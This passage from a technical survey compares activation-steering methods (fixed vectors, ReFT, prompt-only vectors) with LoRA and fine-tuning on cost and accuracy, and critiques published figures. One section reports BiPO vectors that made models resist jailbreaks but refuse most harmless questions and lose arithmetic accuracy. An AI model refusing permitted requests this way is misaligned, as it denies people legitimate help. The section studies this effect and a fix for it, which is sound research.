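Measurements agree with the count for vectors. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) timed several methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found that fixed vectors added negligible time, both when the model read the prompt and when it generated the response. Methods that compute a new vector for each concept can add far more. HyperSteer, for example, runs a second network of 22 or 34 layers before generation starts, which made reading the prompt take more than three times as long.

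### Is a vector cheaper than a prompt?

In the blog post *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu argues that researchers make too much of how little computation and memory steering needs. He estimates that a steering prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds less than 0.06% to computation or cache memory once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, and less than 0.01% at 16,000. If he is right, replacing the prompt with a vector would barely reduce either.

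These figures are too low. His example is a 7B model of width 4,096, but he gives the keys and values a width of only 64 per layer, which is typical of a single attention head. Llama-2 7B has 32 heads of width 128, so its keys and values are each 4,096 wide, 64 times the width he assumes. His formula for the whole forward pass also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which hold two-thirds of each layer's weights.

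The correct count is simple. For each new token, attending to one earlier token takes about $4d$ operations per layer, or $4 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 = 524{,}288$ over 32 layers. The weight matrices take 13.2 billion. With a steering prompt of $x$ tokens in a total context of $C$ tokens, the prompt's share of the arithmetic for each generated token is

$$\frac{524{,}288\,x}{13.2 \times 10^9 + 524{,}288\,C}.$$

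The table compares the result with the percentages in his own table. (Llama-2 accepts only 4,096 tokens, so the last row is for a model of the same shape with a longer limit.)

| Total context | 50-token prompt, published | 50-token prompt, recomputed | 400-token prompt, published | 400-token prompt, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.20% | 0.19% | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| 4,096 | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.24% | 1.37% |
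| 16,384 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.96% |

The two agree at 512 tokens, but at 16,384 the published values are about 15 times too low. They also don't match the post's own formula, which gives about 0.11% for a 400-token prompt at all three lengths. The post's text gives a third set of numbers for the 16,000-token context, 0.0001% for the short prompt and 0.001% for the long one. The long-prompt figure is about a thousand times too low.

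A prompt's share of the KV cache equals its share of the tokens, whatever the model. A 400-token prompt takes up 9.8% of the cache at 4,096 tokens and 2.4% at 16,384. On a busy server, this can reduce the number of conversations that fit in memory. An 80-gigabyte GPU holding Llama-2 7B has room for the caches of about 30 conversations of 4,096 tokens, or about 34 if each is 400 tokens shorter. But if all the conversations begin with the same system prompt, they can share one copy of its cache, so about 34 fit even with the prompt.

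Zhengxuan Wu's formula covers only generation, so it also omits the initial processing of the steering prompt, which Bao and colleagues include. They put the overhead at 84% for a 100-token steering prompt in front of a 20-token instruction. That percentage is relative to the total including the steering prompt, so the model processes six times as many input tokens as it would without the prompt. This still adds little time. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed takes about 11 milliseconds to process 100 more tokens, but at least 850 milliseconds to generate a 128-token response. A server can also save the cache of a fixed system prompt and skip this processing from the second request on.

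His conclusion therefore holds, even though his numbers are wrong. A vector needs thousands of times less arithmetic than a prompt, but the prompt's overhead is around 1% or less in most settings, and few people would train and maintain a vector to avoid that. The exception is a long prompt that differs from user to user on a server that is short of memory.

### Software that can apply the edit

The choice of software can affect speed much more than the intervention's arithmetic does. Weng and colleagues measured about 40 milliseconds per token for three steering methods, which differed by only 0.11 milliseconds. An A800 GPU can read the weights of a 9B model in about 9 milliseconds, so most of the 40 milliseconds probably went to overhead in the program that ran the model.

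Fast inference programs such as vLLM process many requests together and manage the KV cache automatically, but they weren't designed for outside code that changes hidden states. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built steering into vLLM and report that it ran 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as earlier steering software, though none of the speedup comes from reducing the computation in the edit itself.

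Caching can also remove an edit without anyone noticing. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a steering program built on vLLM that cut the time for experiments from several hours to tens of minutes. But vLLM sometimes discards part of a cache and recomputes it later, and the recomputation ran without the steering. An intervention that edits only the prompt would disappear entirely if vLLM recomputed the edited tokens this way.

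Edits near the start of the prompt also make caches harder to share. Two users with different edits can't use the same cache above the edited layer, even if their prompts are identical. Editing only the last few tokens avoids this, as it does in training.

### Damage to other abilities

A steering vector that works well on its target task can make the model much worse at others. Weng and colleagues used BiPO vectors to make two models refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With the vector active, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99% of the attacks, up from 49%. But its accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems fell from 87% to 16%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 97% to 41%.

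Much of this loss may come from needless refusals. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the vector cut the share Llama answered from 93% to 8%. Cao and colleagues' persona vectors, also trained with BiPO, barely affected MMLU scores, but there is no particular reason to expect a vector for a personality trait to stop the model from answering.

Weng and colleagues' remedy is to steer only the requests that need it. They collect hidden states from jailbreak prompts, find the few directions in which these states vary most, and measure how much of a new request's hidden state lies in those directions. If that amount is below a threshold, the program reduces the steering or leaves it out. With this test, Llama scored 89% on GSM8K and still resisted 98% of the attacks, while Qwen scored 95% and resisted 99%. Steering every request instead lowered Qwen's GSM8K accuracy to 34%.

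This doesn't help if the behaviour should appear in every response, as in AxBench. There, the model has to mention apple trees and solve the problem at the same time.

### Prompt-only steering vectors

Bao and colleagues propose editing fewer tokens, by adding an ordinary single-layer steering vector only to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. As with ReFT, this prompt-only vector affects the response through the edited tokens' keys and values, which stay in the KV cache. The edit to the last prompt token also affects the response directly, because the model predicts the first word of the response from that token's hidden state.

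The researchers tried editing different sets of prompt tokens on ten concepts. Editing the whole prompt gave the highest concept ratings but poor overall scores, because the model followed the instruction poorly. Editing only the first tokens had too little effect, probably because these tokens mostly mark the format and later tokens attend to them only weakly. Editing two tokens at each end of the prompt gave the best balance on all three models tested.

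A full-sequence vector, which edits every token, can't be turned into a prompt-only vector by applying it to just four tokens. The two vectors for the same concept point in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.25. The prompt-only vector has to produce its whole effect through attention to a few tokens, so it must be trained separately and have its own strength. Bao and colleagues train that strength jointly with the direction.

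Editing four tokens instead of the full sequence reportedly cuts the computational overhead by a factor of 37. This figure assumes a 20-token prompt and a 128-token response, where a full-sequence vector edits all 148 tokens (148 / 4 = 37). The full-sequence edit accounts for only 0.00003% of the arithmetic, so the saving is negligible. A more useful gain is that generation can run on unmodified software once the model has read the prompt.

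On AxBench, the prompt-only vectors scored slightly higher than the full-sequence ones. With the preference loss and joint training for both, the scores were:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence vector | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Prompt-only vector | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The gain on Qwen is the most convincing, although it was measured on 100 concepts instead of 500. On Gemma-2-9B, the difference is 0.019, measured with a single random seed, and prompting scored 1.075.

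### Arithmetic under steering

The main advantage of prompt-only vectors appears on other tasks. Bao and colleagues had the steered models answer questions from tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, short versions of the two benchmarks with 100 questions each, and averaged the results over vectors for 50 concepts. These are the percentages of correct answers on tinyGSM8K:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
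|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Full-sequence, cross-entropy | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Full-sequence, preference loss | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Prompt-only, cross-entropy | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Prompt-only, preference loss | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

Full-sequence vectors destroy nearly all of the models' ability to solve these problems. This may be because arithmetic steps have to stay correct from token to token, and a full-sequence vector pushes every token toward the concept. The damage is smaller on tinyMMLU, where a single letter is enough for an answer. Gemma-2-9B scored 74.0% there without steering, 62.1% with prompting, 41.3 to 54.2% with full-sequence vectors and 55.4 to 56.2% with prompt-only vectors.

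But do prompt-only vectors preserve arithmetic because they are gentler, or because they barely steer? The tinyGSM8K prompts contain five worked examples and run to about 1,000 tokens, so four edited tokens are a very small part of what the model attends to. Bao and colleagues therefore also rated how well the answers expressed the concept, on the AxBench scale from 0 to 2. For the cross-entropy vectors, the concept ratings were:

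| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence vector | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Prompt-only vector | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

On the two Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors expressed the concept much less, so some of the arithmetic accuracy they preserved comes from weaker steering. On Qwen, both kinds of vector expressed the concept equally strongly, but accuracy was 78.2% with the prompt-only vector and 6.6% with the full-sequence one. This is the best evidence that the choice of tokens itself matters, though it comes from one model. Prompting did better than either vector on Qwen, with a concept rating of 1.55 and an accuracy of 93.4%.

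Turning down a full-sequence vector also protects arithmetic. With the cross-entropy vectors at half strength, Gemma-2-9B had an accuracy of 75.2% and Qwen 82.0%, both higher than with the prompt-only vectors. To test how much steering remained, Bao and colleagues rewrote AxBench instructions to tell the model to avoid the concept. On Gemma-2-9B, the overall score was 0.79 for the full-strength vector, 0.12 at half strength and 0.58 for the prompt-only vector. Prompting scored 0.08, because the instruction to avoid the concept mostly overrode the prompt that asked for it. These results support using prompt-only vectors where users may try to undo the steering. They are weaker evidence for using them on ordinary requests, where nothing opposes the vector and half strength may be enough.

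The accuracy figures probably overstate the damage somewhat. When steered toward programming concepts, the models sometimes answered with correct Python code but didn't state the result, which counted as wrong. Accuracy also varied widely between concepts. With the prompt-only cross-entropy vectors on Gemma-2-9B, it averaged 68.4% with a standard deviation of 17 points. With only 100 questions, a score of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the small tinyMMLU differences are uncertain, but the drop in arithmetic accuracy under full-sequence vectors is far too large to be noise.

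## Accuracy compared with LoRA and full fine-tuning

*ReFT* is the source of the claim that trained interventions match weight tuning with far fewer parameters. The claim holds in some tests and fails badly in others, and the number of trained parameters is a poor predictor of where it holds.

### The 2024 results

*ReFT* covers four kinds of task:

- **Commonsense reasoning:** eight datasets of questions about everyday situations, short passages and school science. The model picks an answer without writing out any reasoning.
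- **Arithmetic:** four sets of word problems. The model writes out its steps before it answers.
- **Instruction-following:** GPT-4 compares the model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins.
- **GLUE:** the language-understanding tasks on which BitFit was tested, here with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

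The table below includes DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. A dash means there is no score.

| Task | Model | LoReFT | LoRA | DoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | 78.1 | – |
| | LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | – |
| | Llama-2 7B | 81.8 | 77.6 | 79.7 | – |
| | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | 85.2 | – |
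| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | – | – |
| | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | – | – |
| Instructions | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | – | 80.9 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | – | 85.6 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | – | 88.6 |

LoReFT scored highest in every commonsense comparison. On LLaMA-7B, it scored 5.5 points higher than LoRA with one twenty-seventh of the parameters. It also outperformed both LoRA and full fine-tuning at following instructions. It scored slightly below full fine-tuning on GLUE, and below LoRA on arithmetic with both models.

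About a third of LoReFT's commonsense lead over LoRA on LLaMA-7B comes from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a short scene. LoReFT scored 93.1 there and LoRA 78.1. On the other seven datasets, LoReFT leads by an average of 4.1 points, and by only 0.4 on BoolQ. DoRA, which trains about as many parameters as LoRA, closes about half or more of the commonsense gap between LoRA and LoReFT on every model except LLaMA-13B.

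Weight tuning may also need fewer parameters than these experiments used. On Llama-2 7B, halving the rank of DoRA raised its average accuracy from 79.7 to 80.5. No LoRA run used as few parameters as LoReFT, so these results don't show how much accuracy LoRA would lose at that size.

The commonsense and arithmetic comparisons leave out full fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about how LoReFT compares with it. On GLUE, LoReFT's 0.015% of RoBERTa-base's parameters is about 19,000, but the method also trains a classifier on top of the model. One matrix in the usual RoBERTa classifier has 590,000 parameters, so the 0.015% can't include the classifier. LoRA needs a classifier too, so the comparison between the two is still fair, but LoReFT trains far more parameters in total than the percentage suggests.

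### Scores copied from earlier papers

*ReFT* takes LoRA's commonsense scores from the DoRA paper, its arithmetic scores from an earlier comparison of adapters, and its instruction and GLUE scores from the RED paper.

Copying LoRA's scores from earlier papers could have favoured either side. The ReFT researchers chose their settings on development data that didn't overlap with the test questions, and they note that much earlier work may have tuned directly on the test sets, which would have inflated LoRA's scores. For the commonsense tests, they reused the LoReFT settings that worked best on held-out GSM8K problems instead of tuning them on commonsense questions.

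However, nobody reran LoRA under the new conditions, and it too might have improved with a new hyperparameter search and as many epochs as LoReFT had. People who invent a method usually tune it more carefully than its competitors, and copied scores don't correct for that.

The instruction-following test has 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. LoReFT's 4.1-point lead over LoRA is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. However, judging models tend to prefer longer responses, and this version of the test doesn't correct for length.

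### The arithmetic gap

Most of LoReFT's deficit in arithmetic comes from GSM8K:

| Dataset | LLaMA-7B, LoReFT | LLaMA-7B, LoRA | LLaMA-13B, LoReFT | LLaMA-13B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 21.4 | 18.9 | 23.6 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 26.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 47.5 |
| MAWPS | 76.2 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| SVAMP | 46.8 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 54.6 |

Including AQuA makes LoReFT look better relative to LoRA. Without it, LoRA leads by 6.5 points on the 7B model and 3.7 on the 13B model. AQuA has five answer options per question, so guessing would score about 20%, and its test set has only 254 questions.

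*ReFT* offers two explanations: an edit to the prompt may lose influence as the response gets longer, and multi-step arithmetic is harder overall. It takes the smaller gap on the 13B model as a sign that the method improves with model size.

The pattern across datasets fits the first explanation. GSM8K problems need several steps, while most MAWPS problems need one or two. But the responses in the instruction test were also long, and LoReFT did best there. Perhaps a weak edit does less harm in that test. A helpful answer can drift a little and still win its comparison, whereas one wrong step in a calculation usually makes the final number wrong.

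### New baselines on newer models

Adila and colleagues themselves ran full fine-tuning, LoRA, ReFT and their own edit, which is applied after every layer, on six tasks. They chose the learning rate for each method from five options. LoRA, ReFT and their edit all had rank 8, and ReFT was applied to every layer. The table gives each method's average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points. The last column shows a simpler version of their edit that adds one fixed vector after each layer.

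| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Their edit | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA was 0.1 points above full fine-tuning, ReFT was 2.8 below it, and one vector per layer was 1.7 below.

ReFT was therefore less accurate than LoRA on all four models, the reverse of the 2024 commonsense result. Adila and colleagues' own edit supports the original claim better, staying within a point of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. LoRA beats the edit by 1.7 points on Qwen3 4B, although they write in their abstract that the edit consistently outperforms LoRA. The edit's lead on Gemma depends on one task, ListOps, where LoRA's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across five runs. On the other five tasks, LoRA averages 0.4 points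 above full fine-tuning and the edit 0.7 below. They ran full fine-tuning only once per task, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

ReFT scored lower on every model than a single vector per layer, which has far fewer parameters, so a lack of parameters can't explain its poor results. A rank-8 LoReFT edit can add any fixed vector to the tokens it edits, so the cause must be either the choice of tokens or the training.

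The choice of which tokens to edit probably affects accuracy. The ReFT baseline edits at most 14 tokens of the prompt, and its largest losses on the Llama model were on ListOps, where the model reads a long nested expression, such as the maximum of 2, 9 and the minimum of 4 and 7, and replies with one number. ReFT scored 49.3, against 66.2 for full fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the model has to track operations all along the prompt, while the edits reach only its two ends. The length of the response can't explain the loss, since the response is hardly longer than the number.

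Short training may account for some of the rest, since most tasks got a single epoch. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has 1,120 training examples, so one epoch in batches of eight gives only 140 updates. ReFT on Gemma reached 27.8% there, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the edit had learned almost nothing. In 2024, by contrast, LoReFT was trained for six epochs on 170,000 commonsense examples. However, the vectors in the last column of the table had just as little training as ReFT on Gemma and learned more.

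The other small interventions, LoFiT and JoLA, did worse on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. They scored about 9 points below full fine-tuning, mainly because both got around 50% on Winogrande, the level expected from guessing. On the other five tasks they trailed by about 3 points. Adila and colleagues ran LoFiT on all attention heads, without the step that selects the best ones, so this is not quite the method that Yin and colleagues proposed. The standard deviations they report for LoFiT and JoLA on Llama-3.2-1B are also identical to those for LoRA and ReFT, which looks like a copying error.

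The arithmetic gap mostly disappeared on Qwen3 4B, where ReFT scored 37.7% on GSM8K, LoRA 37.6% and full fine-tuning 37.0%. But these scores are suspiciously low. In tests by Weng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, a somewhat larger model from the previous generation, scored 97% on GSM8K without steering. Something in the set-up probably held every method back. If so, we can't infer much about their relative strength from these similar scores.

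Adila and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 52,000 instruction-following examples and compared its responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, using a win rate corrected for length.

| Method | Parameters trained | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Their edit, nonlinear | 0.05% | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| ReFT, rank 16, all layers | 0.05% | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.26% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
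| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.52% | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| ReFT, rank 4, four layers | 0.004% | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Small edits perform well in this comparison, though most neighbouring scores differ by about one standard error. The four-layer version of ReFT, the kind that beat every other method in the 2024 test, came last when the other methods were trained on the same data, 2 points below full fine-tuning. This shows that ReFT's lead over LoRA doesn't hold in every setting, but it doesn't refute the 2024 score, because the model, training data and scoring all differ between the two tests.

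### LoReFT on larger models

LoReFT produced its worst result on Gemma-3-27B, even though the arithmetic scores suggested that it improved with model size. The AxBench scores below are from Wu and colleagues, who used RePS as the loss. The steering vector edits one layer, while LoRA and LoReFT have rank 4 and work in four layers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
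| Steering vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. On the 2B model, the three trained methods score about the same. On the 27B model, the vector scores almost three times as high as LoReFT with 1/32 as many parameters. Wu and colleagues write that LoReFT is "failing almost catastrophically" on the larger models.

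Tuning effort explains part of this, since they had given up on tuning LoReFT for the 27B model. They did tune it for the 12B model, where it still reached only about half of the vector's score. The best learning rate for both losses was 0.04, the lowest value in the main grid, which suggests that the search should have included lower rates. For LoRA on the 27B model, where the grid went lower, the best rates were 0.005 and 0.001, and 0.001 was again the lowest value tried. Adila and colleagues searched between 0.0003 and 0.003 for ReFT. Their runs had many more updates, which calls for lower rates, but the difference is large enough to suggest that LoReFT's learning rate on Gemma-3 was too high.

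The choice of edited positions may also explain why LoReFT fell behind the vector. LoReFT edits the first and last five tokens of the prompt, whereas the vector is active on every token, including the response. Responses could be six times as long on Gemma-3 as on Gemma-2, so an edit whose effect fades with distance could have faded more. Two results make this less likely to be the main cause. LoRA also acts on every token, yet it fell well behind the vector too. And the prompt-only vectors that Bao and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-32B edit four tokens but outscored full-sequence vectors, although only in short responses.

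Model size alone is a poor explanation, because in Adila and colleagues' tests the gap between ReFT and full fine-tuning was smallest on the largest model. LoReFT's accuracy seems to depend heavily on finding the right settings, and the search takes more compute as the model grows. This is a practical disadvantage even if a perfectly tuned LoReFT would do well.

### Training with a reward

Small edits perform best in reinforcement learning (RL). Adila and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, rewarding correct answers to GSM8K problems. Before this training, the model got 10.2% right. LoRA raised this to 81.5%, and the edit after every layer raised it to 84.7% with one thirteenth as many parameters. Each figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation below 1 point, so the lead is clear, at least for this model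 and task.

The starting score of about a tenth surely understates how many of these problems a model trained to imitate R1's solutions can solve. The experiment limited responses to about 1,000 tokens, and R1-style models tend to reason at length, so many attempts may have hit that limit before reaching an answer. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning to finish within the limit and state the result clearly.

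Even simpler edits have done well at reasoning. According to *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026), Sinii and colleagues (2025) trained only steering vectors, which amounts to training only biases, with a reward for correct mathematics. This matched or nearly matched RL on all the weights. The 2026 paper also cites *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) for the finding that RL can reach most of its gain with very few trained parameters.

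### Steering vectors in image models

Meral and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, though it concerns image and video generation. A diffusion transformer turns random noise into an image over a few dozen steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the noisy image. RL can improve such a model with rewards for rendering requested text correctly, including the right objects, or scoring highly under a second model trained on human preferences.

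They took eight publicly available models that others had already tuned with RL. For each one, they froze the original model and added vectors to the output of every layer. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token, but could differ by layer, by denoising stage, and between the text and image parts of the model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium needed 188 vectors with 288,768 parameters in total, one sixty-fifth as many as the LoRA trained with RL.

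The loss made no use of the reward. Gradient descent adjusted the vectors $s$ to match the velocities of the RL-tuned model:

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u_s(x_t, t, y) - u_{\text{RL}}(x_t, t, y) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy image at stage $t$, $y$ is the prompt, and $u_s$ and $u_{\text{RL}}$ are the velocities that the steered and RL-tuned models predict.

On the six image models, the vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement in reward. On the two video models they recovered 89.8% and 111.9%. (A share above 100% is possible because the loss matched velocities and not rewards, so the remaining error can raise the reward by chance.)

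Then they trained the vectors directly with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for these models, starting from zero. The vectors gained 104.6% as much as the RL-tuned model on text rendering and 103.6% as much on human preference. In a separate study, 25 raters found the steered images about as good as those of the RL-tuned models. These results show that fixed vectors could achieve the full gain and that the few percent lost in the first experiment came from the fitting procedure. They don't prove that vectors would beat a LoRA trained for equally long, because the comparison was with published checkpoints.

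How can one vector help with prompts that ask for entirely different words or objects? The frozen attention layers turn it into a different change for each token. Suppose an image token puts a share $m$ of its attention on the text and the rest on the image. If the same vector $\delta$ is added to the key of every text token, the new share $m'$ satisfies

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d_h}},$$

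where $q$ is the image token's query and $d_h$ is the width of the attention head. Take two image tokens that each put half of their attention on the text. If the exponent is 1 for one of them and −1 for the other, their shares become 73% and 27%. The added vector was the same, but the queries were different.

An experiment supports this account. When the researchers gave image tokens the text as it would have been without steering, only 20.5% of the gain in text rendering remained. The RL-tuned model kept 26.4% of its gain under the same treatment, so RL and the vectors appear to work in a similar way.

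Meral and colleagues repeated the fitting with models fine-tuned using DreamBooth, a supervised method that teaches a model a new subject from example pictures. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people and 73% to 95% for four other subjects. A LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more.

After RL, that same-size LoRA did not have this advantage. It did not differ significantly from the vectors on the Stable Diffusion and FLUX image models or on one video model. On the other video model, it recovered 69.7%, compared with 111.9% for the vectors. Both methods had the same number of parameters throughout, so parameter count can't explain why LoRA did better only after supervised training.

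### Does RL only select what the model can already do?

Meral and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of RL mostly steers a model toward things it can already compute, whereas supervised training can add information the model lacks. If so, a small edit should be enough for RL, which only has to select a behaviour, but might be too small or too simple to store the new information from supervised training.

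We would expect this because GRPO can only reinforce what the model already sometimes gets right, and because its rewards carry little information. A right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit, so one pass through 7,000 problems with six answers each gives at most 42,000 bits. A rank-8 edit in every layer of DeepSeek's small model has about 690,000 parameters, which is plenty to store that much information. A written solution, by contrast, can provide new information with every token that the model gave a low probability.

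The image results are consistent with the idea that RL and the vectors select from what the model already produces. Meral and colleagues looked at prompts for specific objects on which the original model had failed with three random seeds. With a fourth seed it succeeded 14.9% of the time, so it could already produce these images but rarely did. The vectors recovered 97.7% of RL's gain on these prompts. On the model tuned for human preference, both RL and the vectors also roughly halved the variety of images for a given prompt, as one would expect from selection.

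With supervised training, Adila and colleagues' edit stayed within a point of full fine-tuning on average, and LoReFT also did well on instruction data. If supervised training always added information, both should have fallen short throughout. How well small edits do may depend on whether the target requires something the model lacks, whichever loss is used. In BoolQ, for example, the passage contains the information needed to answer, so the model mainly has to learn what kind of reply the task calls for.

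Several earlier findings support this revised version:

- With 1,000 instruction examples in place of 64 times as many, LoReFT still won 81.9% of its comparisons, about as many as LoRA did with the full dataset. Llama-2 can't have learned much about the world from 1,000 responses. It probably learned how to present what it already knew.
- The small edit that made LLaMA-7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* managed far fewer random tokens, although the loss was supervised in both cases. Only the book could already have been in the weights.
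- On GLUE, LoReFT trailed full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base by more than 4 points on the two largest datasets, MNLI and QQP, which have over 350,000 examples each. On two of the smallest, MRPC and RTE, it was ahead. Larger datasets contain more to learn, and Ben-Zaken and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained only biases.

LoReFT's smaller number of parameters may also explain why it trailed LoRA on arithmetic in 2024. The original LLaMA models were weak at mathematics, so the worked solutions could have taught them something new, and LoRA had 27 times as many parameters in which to store it. Response length is another possible explanation, and the published scores aren't enough to distinguish between the two. It would help to train LoReFT and LoRA on the same problems with equal numbers of parameters, or to let LoReFT edit the response.

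The DreamBooth result is the closest to a direct test, but it is less decisive than it appears. Fixed vectors still captured at least two thirds of the likeness of people the model had never seen. An image model can already draw many kinds of face, so selecting the nearest one may account for much of that likeness. The same-size LoRA did better, which shows that letting the change depend on the input helped, but not necessarily that new information was the reason.

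The RL results also don't prove that RL can't teach a model anything new. Meral and colleagues leave open whether more complex changes wouldn't increase these rewards, or whether current RL methods fail to find such changes. All eight of their models were trained with policy gradients, so the finding may not carry over to preference losses such as DPO. None of these experiments used a reward to train a skill that the model lacked entirely. Where the starting success rate is known, the model already succeeded at least one time in ten before training.

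## Accuracy and cost compared with contrastive means

Computing a contrastive mean takes two averages and a subtraction. Training a vector on the same small dataset takes roughly 16 times as much arithmetic in a 9B model. On AxBench, a trained vector scored two to three times as high as the contrastive mean. On multiple-choice tests of ordinary behaviours, such as flattering the user, the two methods have scored about the same.

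### Separating texts and changing the output

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a contrastive mean as capturing the main direction that differentiates two datasets. The calculation does not use any layers above the chosen one.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, show that a contrastive mean can also be seen as a gradient step, taken on the loss

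$$L = -\sum_i \big\lVert h_i^+ - h_i^- \big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the hidden states for the two responses in pair $i$. This loss falls as the hidden states move further apart, whatever effect that has on the text. An optimized vector instead follows the gradient of a loss on the model's output.

A toy model of width 2 shows how far the two directions can diverge. Let the hidden state be $(x, y)$, where $x$ depends on writing style and $y$ on how much the text is about bridges. The bridge texts and the other texts have different authors, so they differ more in style than in subject. The mean hidden state is $(4, 1)$ for the bridge texts and $(0, 0)$ for the others. Later layers use only $y$, and they make the next word a bridge word with probability $\sigma(2y - 3)$.

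- Without steering, a hidden state of (0, 0) gives a probability of 5%.
- Adding the contrastive mean, (4, 1), raises it to 27%.
- The gradient of the log-probability is $(1-p)(0, 2)$, so every training step moves the vector along $y$. An optimized vector of the same length is (0, 4.1), and it raises the probability to over 99%.

Multiplying the contrastive mean by 4 also gets above 99%, but it moves $x$ to 16, four times its average in the bridge texts. That is harmless here because later layers don't use $x$. In a real model, such an unusual value would probably affect later layers and make the generated text worse.

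Optimized vectors can lower the training loss through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, which may make them less reliable on other prompts. For example, a third coordinate might stay near zero in all natural text but strongly affect later layers. Gradient descent can find this coordinate, even though a mean over natural texts can't. Distributed alignment search had a similar problem when it found subspaces that steered the output of untrained networks.

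Knowing how well two sets of texts separate also helps little in predicting what the vector will do to a particular new input. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests vectors that each average 80 differences between correct and wrong answers. Vectors were longer and had stronger effects when the hidden states for the two kinds of answer were further apart, but much of the extra effect disappeared when the vectors had equal lengths. Which answer gained more depended on the question.

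### AxBench scores

The main trained method in the original AxBench comparison is ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction $w$ of length 1. Wu and colleagues designed it to detect a concept and steer toward it with the same vector. For each token it computes an activation, $a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$. During training, the edit is

$$h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w,$$

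so the average of the $k$ largest activations in the text sets the strength. The loss is cross-entropy on the response plus a penalty on the remaining activations, which pushes $w$ to respond to only a few tokens. At test time, ReFT-r1 and the contrastive mean both add their vector at the best of 14 strengths.

The table gives steering scores from 0 to 2 for each layer (L). The last column gives detection accuracy, which the next subsection explains.

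| Method | Gemma-2-2B, L10 | Gemma-2-2B, L20 | Gemma-2-9B, L20 | Gemma-2-9B, L31 | Detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Contrastive mean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained at factor 1 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.912 |

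ReFT-r1 beats the contrastive mean by a wide margin at all four sites. It comes close to prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model, but prompting does far better than both methods on the 9B model.

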